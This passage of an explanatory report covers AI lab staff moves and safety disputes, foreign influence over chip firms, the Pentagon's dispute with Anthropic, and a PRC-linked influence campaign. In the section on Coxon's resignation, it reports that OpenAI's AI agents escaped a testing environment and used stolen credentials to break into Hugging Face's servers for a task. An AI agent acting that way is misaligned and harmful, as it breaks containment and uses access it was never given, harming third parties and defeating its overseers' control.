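Two of Meta's recruits returned to OpenAI within about a month. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had also hired a prominent researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs. But Shengjia Zhao, one of the seven recruits from OpenAI, was still Meta's chief scientist in July 2026.

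### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab early the next year. In August 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Zuckerberg had tried to buy the company, and that Meta had then approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. At first none accepted, but Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, moved to Meta in October.

On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that Thinking Machines had parted ways with Barret Zoph, another co-founder and its chief technology officer. About an hour later, OpenAI said it was rehiring Zoph along with Luke Metz, also a co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz. Reporters heard conflicting accounts of why Zoph had left, mostly from unnamed sources. OpenAI told its staff it did not share Thinking Machines' concerns about him.

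Meta had used money to hire away one co-founder in several months, while OpenAI gained three senior people on the day of a quarrel. However, Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the hires, wrote that they had been "in the works for several weeks". OpenAI was therefore recruiting before the dispute became public. Its offer may have helped cause the break, or it may have approached people who were already unhappy. Without the private messages, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI exploited the crisis or helped provoke it.

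Thinking Machines survived. John Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* as the company's chief scientist in July. He had co-founded OpenAI and worked at Anthropic before joining Murati.

### Departures from Google

In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and in the same week it lost John Jumper, known for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Shazeer had returned to Google less than two years earlier through a 2024 deal with his start-up, Character.AI, for which Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion.

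In August Jeff Dean, who had been at Google since 1999, left with several other researchers to found a company. Demis Hassabis gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist. The Week quotes Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson as writing that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out among its leaders.

That suspicion is only an allegation, and Shazeer and Jumper had left two months before the change. They might have known about a disagreement among senior leaders, or just had better offers. Dean seems to have left on good terms, since Alphabet invested in his company. His departure looks like the usual case of someone drawn by venture funding and the chance to be in charge.

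| When | Who moved | Where | Did a dispute come first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic | Yes, over safety and resources |
| June 2025 | Seven researchers | OpenAI to Meta | No sign of one |
| January 2026 | Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz | Thinking Machines to OpenAI | Yes, but OpenAI was already recruiting |
| June 2026 | Shazeer | Google to OpenAI | None documented |
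| June 2026 | Jumper | Google to Anthropic | None documented |
| August 2026 | Dean and several others | Google to a new company | A falling-out among leaders is alleged, but Dean apparently left on good terms |

Most of the best-known staff moves since 2025 did not require a governance crisis. A rich competitor can hire a lab's staff at any time, though a dispute can make them cheaper to hire and quicker to decide to leave.

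### What a competitor gets with a team

A competitor mainly gains the researchers' skill and some knowledge of their former employer's plans. The law lets people use their general experience in a new job but not their former employer's trade secrets. That boundary is hard to enforce, as xAI found when its case against OpenAI failed twice. Knowledge of plans also goes out of date quickly, because AI labs release new models every few months.

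A team that moves together brings working habits that would take strangers months to develop. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) studied star stock analysts who changed employers. On average, their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was largest for those who moved alone or to a firm with weaker resources. Those who moved with colleagues, or to a firm with better resources, showed no significant decline.

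Stock analysts do much of their work alone, while hundreds of people may contribute to one AI model, so a researcher who moves alone may lose even more than an analyst would. If so, a competitor should care more about hiring part of a working team than about any one recruit's fame. A governance dispute is an unusually good opportunity to do this because it can make several colleagues unhappy at once.

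A departing team leaves behind the old lab's model weights, code and data, unless it steals them. It also loses access to the lab's computers and to the engineers, managers and suppliers who kept its experiments running. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff was exceptional because Microsoft had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Most competitors would have to give the team new tools and wait while it rebuilt what it had lost.

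The competitor may gain simply because the lab that lost staff is weaker. Those who stay have to take over unfinished work and may wonder what the people who left knew. This benefit is the hardest to measure, but Chen's memo suggests that OpenAI's managers worried about it.

A departure can hurt a lab more when the person starts a new company than when they join an established competitor. *Who Leaves, Where To, and Why Worry?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2012) found this pattern among American law firms, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, fits it too. Google has reduced its losses by owning part of the companies that its people join or found. It has stakes in Dean's start-up and in Anthropic, so it can still profit a little from Jumper's work.

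### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The disputes of 2026 were mostly about safety, and many go back to one incident. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task, ABC News reported.

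The incident contributed to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought people were underestimating what AI could do. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), his posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation.

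Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Other colleagues called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to paddo, Amodei then wrote that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but also published a plan to continue building AI.

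It is hard to see what a competitor could have gained from Coxon's departure and warning. He had criticised OpenAI in the same posts, so OpenAI could hardly use them to win over Anthropic's staff or customers. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he also gave up his equity to leave, so money probably mattered less to him than to most people recruiters approach. Anthropic's record stock market listing went ahead ten weeks later. It might have raised more without his warning, but investors evidently did not panic.

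### The petition

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared in late July, after the Hugging Face incident. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but does not ask for an immediate pause. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the first signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later reached 1,171, including 394 who worked at OpenAI.

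Leaders at two of the largest labs supported the petition, although its many signatures made it look like a revolt. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did Chen and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it publicly. Meta was more divided. Zuckerberg argued against the petition the day it came out, although his chief scientist had signed it, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.

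Huxiu also reports that some critics suspected leading companies of using regulation to change the rules because they had lost ground. This suspicion is reasonable when a company's executives sign a petition about their whole industry. But if a slowdown applied to every frontier lab, it is not obvious which of them would gain. A lab or country outside the agreement would gain the most, which is presumably why the signatories asked for an international effort.

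### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations. It also said it had carried out a "thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

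The researchers answered on 8 October in posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They gave these accounts:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
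| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and senior people supported the work |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked to lose it; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

They also denied leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about OpenAI's newest model. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

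OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, including the continued use of outside auditors.

The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. The researchers accept that they communicated extensively with outsiders and that Wang opened the email. They disagree with OpenAI about whether any of this broke a rule, and they say some of the rules were new or unfinished. OpenAI may know about other violations it has not described, and employers often have legal reasons to say little about people they have dismissed. But outsiders cannot check whether there was a pattern of misconduct without knowing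 at least one example.

### Did outsiders use these disputes?

The three researchers do not accuse a competitor or a foreign state of playing any part in their dismissal. In its public explanation, OpenAI cites how they handled information but does not name a competitor as the recipient. Outsiders might still have hired unhappy colleagues afterwards or spread the criticism further, but such activity often takes months to become public.

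There is better evidence about the US government, which did not clearly benefit from the staff revolts. Researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon, Curi reported, and policymakers were frustrated with companies that opposed and supported the same regulation at different times. Staff also said they had helped persuade OpenAI to cooperate more closely with state legislators. The company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

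Internal division makes a company harder for a government to understand, but it can also help the company negotiate. Executives have a good reason to refuse a proposal if they can truthfully say their best scientists would quit over it. Researchers who make a lab look weak to one official may also give it a better alternative to a deal in talks with another.

### Does open dissent make a lab easier to exploit?

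Open dissent gives outsiders information. When employees publicly agree that their company is behaving dangerously, recruiters learn whom to call and what to promise, and opponents can quote the employees in lawsuits or hearings. A foreign intelligence service could read the same posts. Working closely with outside groups is riskier still, because each person who receives sensitive material might lose or leak it. Balesni says he removed the sensitive details first, but even a careful researcher can misjudge what a competitor would find useful.

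Banning dissent does not remove the grievance, though. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either complain or leave, and that those who care most about its quality are often the first to go. At a frontier lab, they can leave for a competitor. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a similar pattern at technology companies, in which managers stop supporting a team that works on social or safety problems and some of its members then turn to reporters or write open letters.

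Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is the most relevant to foreign exploitation. He worked at OpenAI until 2024 and, after a serious incident, shared with the board a security memo he had written. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said the company formally warned him for sharing the memo and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. He said OpenAI later cited the memo when it dismissed him. The company has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. If his account is accurate, OpenAI discouraged its staff from reporting weaknesses that a foreign state could use.

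Some broader evidence suggests that internal complaints are a healthy sign. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) studied reports that employees made through internal hotlines at American public companies, and found that companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This may be because well-run companies are better at encouraging reports. The study supports internal dissent much more than public dissent, because a private hotline is very different from a post that millions of people read.

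OpenAI's 2023 crisis also began with doubts about Altman that Sutskever and Murati kept from most of the staff. If the two had shared those doubts earlier, the dispute might have been smaller, or the directors might have learned how little support they had. Sutskever and Murati might also have been fired, which is presumably one reason they kept quiet.

Suppressing disagreement probably exposes a lab more than tolerating it does. Amodei could answer Coxon by largely agreeing with him, and the argument stayed mostly about AI. That was easier for him than for most chief executives, since he had warned about the same dangers for years. Within about a week of OpenAI's dismissals, a public letter appeared and a second argument began, about whether its staff could speak freely.

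Labs have to protect secrets, even from well-meaning employees, and OpenAI may have been right to dismiss all three. But its remaining researchers still don't know which of their colleagues' actions were grounds for dismissal. Some will probably stop contacting METR, and others may become more receptive to approaches from competitors.

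## Have governments used company disputes to gain control of technology?

A competitor can offer jobs to a troubled lab's staff, but a government can also suspend directors, refuse to register new ones, block a sale or ban exports. Nobody has shown that a foreign state has done any of this to a frontier lab during a governance crisis. The best evidence comes from the chip industry, where British, Chinese and Dutch authorities have each been involved in a dispute over who ran a company.

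### Imagination Technologies

Imagination, a company based near London, designs graphics processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. In April 2017 its largest customer, Apple, said it would stop using the designs, and Imagination's shares lost most of their value in a day. The private equity firm Canyon Bridge agreed to buy the weakened company that September for £550 million. Almost all of Canyon Bridge's money came from China Reform Holdings, a Chinese state-owned investment company. Also in September, President Trump blocked Canyon Bridge from buying an American chipmaker, Lattice, but the British government let the Imagination sale go ahead.

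In April 2020 China Reform tried to put four of its own people on Imagination's board. The chief executive, Ron Black, objected, and two other senior executives resigned. Ministers had little legal power to act. The Enterprise Act 2002 let them intervene in a merger, generally within four months, but the Imagination deal was more than two years old and no new acquisition was under way. Ministers asked the owners for explanations, and the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee opened an inquiry. China Reform dropped the plan within days.

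Canyon Bridge, backed by China Reform, had legal control of Imagination throughout. Practical control was more divided, because the company's designs were worth much less without the British engineers who understood them. Publicity stopped China Reform from installing the four directors but didn't change who owned the company. Black lost his job that spring. He says the owners wanted to move the company's technology to China, and the BBC reported in 2025 that an employment tribunal had found his dismissal unfair because he was a whistleblower. Imagination later licensed designs to several Chinese chipmakers, which British law generally allowed. China Reform probably didn't need the four seats, since an owner that can replace the chief executive already has most of the influence that extra directors would bring.

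### Arm China

Arm, a British company owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, designs the processors in nearly all smartphones. In 2018 it sold 51% of its Chinese business, Arm China, to investors led by the Chinese firm Hopu. Arm China's chief executive, Allen Wu, had set up an investment fund that the board considered a conflict of interest. In June 2020 the board voted 7 to 1 to dismiss him over it, but he refused to leave.

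Wu could stay after his dismissal because he had the company seal. A Chinese company acts through an official seal and a registered legal representative. A document stamped with the seal usually binds the company, and officials normally want a stamped application before registering a new representative. Wu was the representative and kept the seal, so the board could not complete the paperwork to replace him. He went on running the business, dismissed managers who sided with the board, and had the company sue over his dismissal.

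For 22 months Wu kept practical control of Arm China, although the board had legal control. The Chinese authorities influenced the dispute mainly by not settling it. In April 2022 officials in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative, and Wu's stamp lost its power. Nobody has shown that the government supported him. Officials may have been waiting for the courts or seen no reason to hurry for a foreign shareholder.

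Arm removed Wu but did not gain control of Arm China. Before selling shares in the United States, Arm stated in its *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2023) that Arm China operated independently, although it supplied about 24% of Arm's revenue. Arm also disclosed late payments and trouble getting accurate information from Arm China. An American lab has no company seal, and the nearest equivalent is probably administrator access to the servers that hold its model weights. A board that dismissed a chief executive would need the cooperation of whoever had that access.

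### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that carmakers buy in enormous numbers. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech took control of it in 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, later became Nexperia's chief executive. The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. In late September 2025 it extended the blacklist's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, including Nexperia.

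Zhang was already in conflict with Nexperia's European managers, who objected to large orders Nexperia had placed with a Chinese chip factory he owned. He restricted their powers and announced their dismissal.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to stop Nexperia from moving assets, technology or staff without his approval. Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case* describes the order as an asset freeze on national security grounds. The next day the managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company disputes. The chamber suspended Zhang at once, and within a week it had appointed a temporary director and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

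A court removed the chief executive, Zhang, at the request of his colleagues. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of its ruling of February 2026, states that the minister's order played no role in the decision. But the American government had wanted the same result. The court's October ruling revealed that American officials had told the Dutch foreign ministry in June that Zhang would almost certainly have to be replaced if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the blacklist. This gave his colleagues a strong commercial argument for replacing him, but it doesn't show that they were acting for Washington, since they had serious complaints of their own.

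Wingtech lost legal control, although its holding company still owns the shares. The administrator votes all except one of them. The court left the holding company in control of one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and see the information given to shareholders.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged and tested about 70% of its chips. Managers there told employees to ignore instructions from the Dutch head office, which then stopped sending the plants wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. Several carmakers cut production. *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), by the law firm CMS, attributes the chip shortage to the breakdown in relations between the Netherlands and China. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the end of October, China began allowing exports for civilian use, and on 19 November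 Karremans suspended his order.

The dispute continued because the court's measures did not depend on the minister. In February 2026 the court found valid reasons to doubt how Zhang had run the company, ordered an investigation and kept him suspended. It also criticised some of Wingtech's actions since October, and acknowledged that the split between Nexperia's Chinese divisions and the rest of the company, which developed after the court first intervened, had severely disrupted production. Nexperia welcomed the ruling in its *Update on company developments* (2026).

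Each side has since used the courts of the country where it is stronger. By the end of August 2026 a Chinese court had frozen up to 2.14 billion yuan (about $300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment business, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026). The court also froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that in November Nexperia filed a suit in the Netherlands against Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese business for an estimated $2 billion, and that a Dutch court protected Nexperia's intellectual property in the European Union. Nexperia alleges that the defendants built a separate supply chain in China that now competes with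 it. Wingtech rejects the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

By mid-November the court's appointees were preparing to ask investors whether they wanted a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the appointees deny planning to break up the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating Nexperia's Chinese operations. Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value since the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

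Neither government gained control of the whole company. The Dutch court could decide who voted the shares, but it could not enforce its orders at a factory in Guangdong. Frontier labs have no comparable factories in China, but they train and run models in data centres abroad, where the host government would have similar practical power over the buildings and machines.

### What triggers a foreign investment review?

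Many countries now screen foreign purchases before a dispute of this kind can start. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, examines deals for national security risks. It can review any purchase that gives a foreign buyer control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also been able to review much smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets certain rights.

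| Arrangement | Can CFIUS normally review it? |
| --- | --- |
| Buying control | Yes, in any industry |
| A small stake in a critical-technology company, with a board or observer seat, access to technical secrets or a say in decisions | Yes, however small the stake |
| A small stake with none of those rights | Usually not |
| A loan | Usually not, unless the lender gets an owner's rights or a likely default would give it control |
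| A contract to supply chips, electricity or data centres | Usually not, though export controls may apply |
| Hiring the company's researchers | No |

Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but some are compulsory. For example, an investor that is at least 49% owned by a foreign government must notify CFIUS if it is buying at least 25% of the votes in a critical-technology company. CFIUS can open a case on its own initiative, even after a deal has closed.

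The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) often approves a purchase with conditions. It can bar the investor from certain technology, require American directors or a government-approved security officer, and make the company store data in the United States. The companies pay for these measures, including any outside monitor. If no conditions would be enough, the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had made a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had backed.

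The table has gaps because the law covers ownership and the rights that come with it, while lenders and suppliers mainly have a right to be paid. Reviewing every loan and contract would also overwhelm the committee with harmless deals. But a lender may have more influence over a lab that needs money next month than a shareholder with 5% of the votes.

A change in an existing foreign investor's rights can trigger a CFIUS review, but a governance crisis alone does not. A foreign fund that demanded a board seat in return for emergency money would probably face one, while a fund that offered an emergency loan probably would not. A full review can take 90 days, or 105 if the president has to decide, while OpenAI's crisis lasted five. The wait protects a lab from a hasty foreign purchase, but it could also leave the lab short of cash.

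Britain strengthened its rules soon after the Imagination dispute. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must report stakes above 25% in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, and ministers can examine smaller stakes that give material influence. They can also review some deals up to five years later. In November 2022 they used this power to make Nexperia sell at least 86% of a chip factory in Wales it had taken over the year before.

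### Foreign state money in frontier labs

Foreign states have openly bought small stakes in American AI labs. MGX, an investment company created by Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. It has also invested in xAI, as have state funds from Qatar and Oman. Humain, a Saudi state company, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026. The same month, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round, in which MGX also invested. The Qatar Investment Authority had invested in an earlier Anthropic round.

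None of these stakes comes close to giving its holder control. Musk has most of the votes at xAI's parent company, and OpenAI's investors cannot appoint directors. Any influence would have to come from the prospect of more money. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which *Wired* obtained, Amodei wrote that an implicit promise to invest in future rounds could give Gulf governments some soft power over Anthropic. He wanted the money anyway because competitors were taking it, and he intended to refuse if the investors asked for anything in return. Refusing is easier now that Anthropic has raised so much on the stock market.

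A foreign state may gain more leverage from hosting an AI lab's data centres than from owning its shares. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a very large computing site in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chairs MGX and is the UAE's national security adviser. A host government could delay permits or electricity during a dispute. This is only an inference from cases such as Nexperia, and Abu Dhabi would have good reasons not to try it, since the site depends on American chips that Washington can withhold.

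A shareholder's collapse can also put part of a lab up for sale, as happened to Anthropic. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022, had paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic. FTX's administrators had to turn the shares into cash for creditors, and in March 2024 they agreed to sell about two-thirds of them for $884 million. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund.

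CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. If so, Anthropic chose to treat Saudi Arabia differently from another Gulf monarchy, which American law did not require. The shares carried no votes, so the buyers could not have gained a say in how the company was run. Anthropic was probably more concerned about its reputation, and about who might later claim a relationship with it, than about control.

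### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The strongest government pressure on a frontier lab has come from the lab's own government. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was over a contract and did not involve a board crisis. Amodei remained chief executive, no director tried to remove him, and it was clear who spoke for the company.

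The fullest account is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and the government's records. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while those terms were in force.

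In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote existing surveillance law. He and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, exchanged draft terms from December until early March.

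The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude but told Anthropic's representatives that he had "many other vendors to choose from", none of which had raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as dangerous to national security and the other as essential to it.

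Amodei refused in public on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

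Taken literally, that sentence could have destroyed Anthropic, which rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell to the military. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower, and excluded Anthropic only from supplying national security systems. The same morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Either he did not believe the department's assessment of the risk, or he thought the right contract would remove it.

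### How quickly OpenAI replaced Anthropic

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. It could move quickly because it already supplied the Pentagon, as did Google and xAI, and because Altman had begun negotiating before the deadline. Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits. But its contract allowed "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording the Pentagon wanted, and relied on existing law and OpenAI's technical controls to enforce the limits. Amodei called these controls "safety theater" in a message to his staff, and apologised for its tone after it leaked.

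In a note to employees published on 2 March, Altman admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed. He said he had been trying to calm the dispute, but that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI then amended the contract to bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Its head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the agreement. Less than two weeks later, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

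Nobody has shown that OpenAI had any part in the Pentagon's decision to punish Anthropic, so OpenAI exploited the dispute rather than provoked it. Altman had also said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Still, Hegseth could do without Anthropic partly because he expected another company to sign. A competitor can weaken a lab's bargaining position by being available, even if its executives defend the lab.

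Replacing the software took much longer than signing the contract. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its units 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the work was still going on. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), the department's chief technology officer said about 90% of classified AI work had already moved. A competitor can therefore win a customer in an afternoon, but the old supplier may still be doing part of the work six months later. If the two sides had settled their dispute in the spring, Anthropic might have kept much of that work.

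The public reaction favoured Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, ahead of ChatGPT. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% that day from the day before. Anthropic said its free users had grown by more than 60% since January and its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. Some of this growth came before the dispute, and a one-day jump in removals can have little lasting effect.

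These gains do not cancel the losses, because the people who downloaded Claude were not the customers who left. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its revenue still grew fast enough for a record stock market listing in November. A lab with a weaker product, or without a principle that the public could easily understand, might have lost the contracts without any such gains.

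### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. One case went to Judge Rita Lin in California and the other directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government no longer disputed this. The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that had criticised them in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

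The appeals court was more deferential. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation during the case because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson disagreed because, according to Constantin, she read the law as aimed at sabotage, especially by hostile states, and not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

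Katsas's argument has some merit. Anthropic could not alter a model the Pentagon already had, but it would train the next one, and a customer cannot easily check everything a new model has learned to refuse. But this is also true of OpenAI and every other supplier. In Lin's case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than competing models, so the main difference between Anthropic and the other suppliers is its public disagreement.

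Meanwhile, other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House staff. Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in early September despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and described an administration that did not fully agree about the company.

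The government has also sought more power over AI suppliers in general. In June a presidential memo required them to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. Constantin reported that the United States also ordered Anthropic to suspend two models that month, and that developers in India lost access overnight. The government did not need a court's approval before issuing the order.

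On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear its case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until they agree, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, even though Lin has struck down the parallel designation.

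## Do foreign influence operations target AI companies, and do they work?

Hegseth acted against Anthropic openly and in his own name. A foreign government that wanted to hurt an American lab would probably hide its part. It could run an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert effort to shape opinion by concealing who is speaking. The closest documented case at a frontier lab comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which the company published in June. (PRC is short for the People's Republic of China.)

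### A false story about stolen data

OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts behind what it called the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign. The users asked for political cartoons and short comments in English, which then appeared on X. The cartoons attacked American trade and technology policy, and the users specified that they should show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* describes one in which Trump swings a mallet marked "Tech Dominance" into a wall marked "Global Future". The users also asked for posts in Italian, Japanese and the form of written Chinese used in Taiwan.

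The cartoons were not about OpenAI, but the X accounts that posted them were in contact with other accounts that did attack the company. From late 2025, these other accounts claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI calls the claims entirely false. Ben Nimmo, the investigator who wrote the report, told journalists that the breach "never happened", according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

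The lie was fairly plausible. In November 2025 OpenAI had announced a real but much smaller incident, in which an attacker copied the names and email addresses of some users of its developer platform from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. The attacker got no conversations or passwords. OpenAI doesn't mention the incident in its report on the fake accounts, but people who half remembered the news might have found the posts easier to believe.

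### How strong is the link to China?

OpenAI had to link the ChatGPT users to China, and then link the accounts that posted those users' cartoons to the accounts that complained about stolen data.

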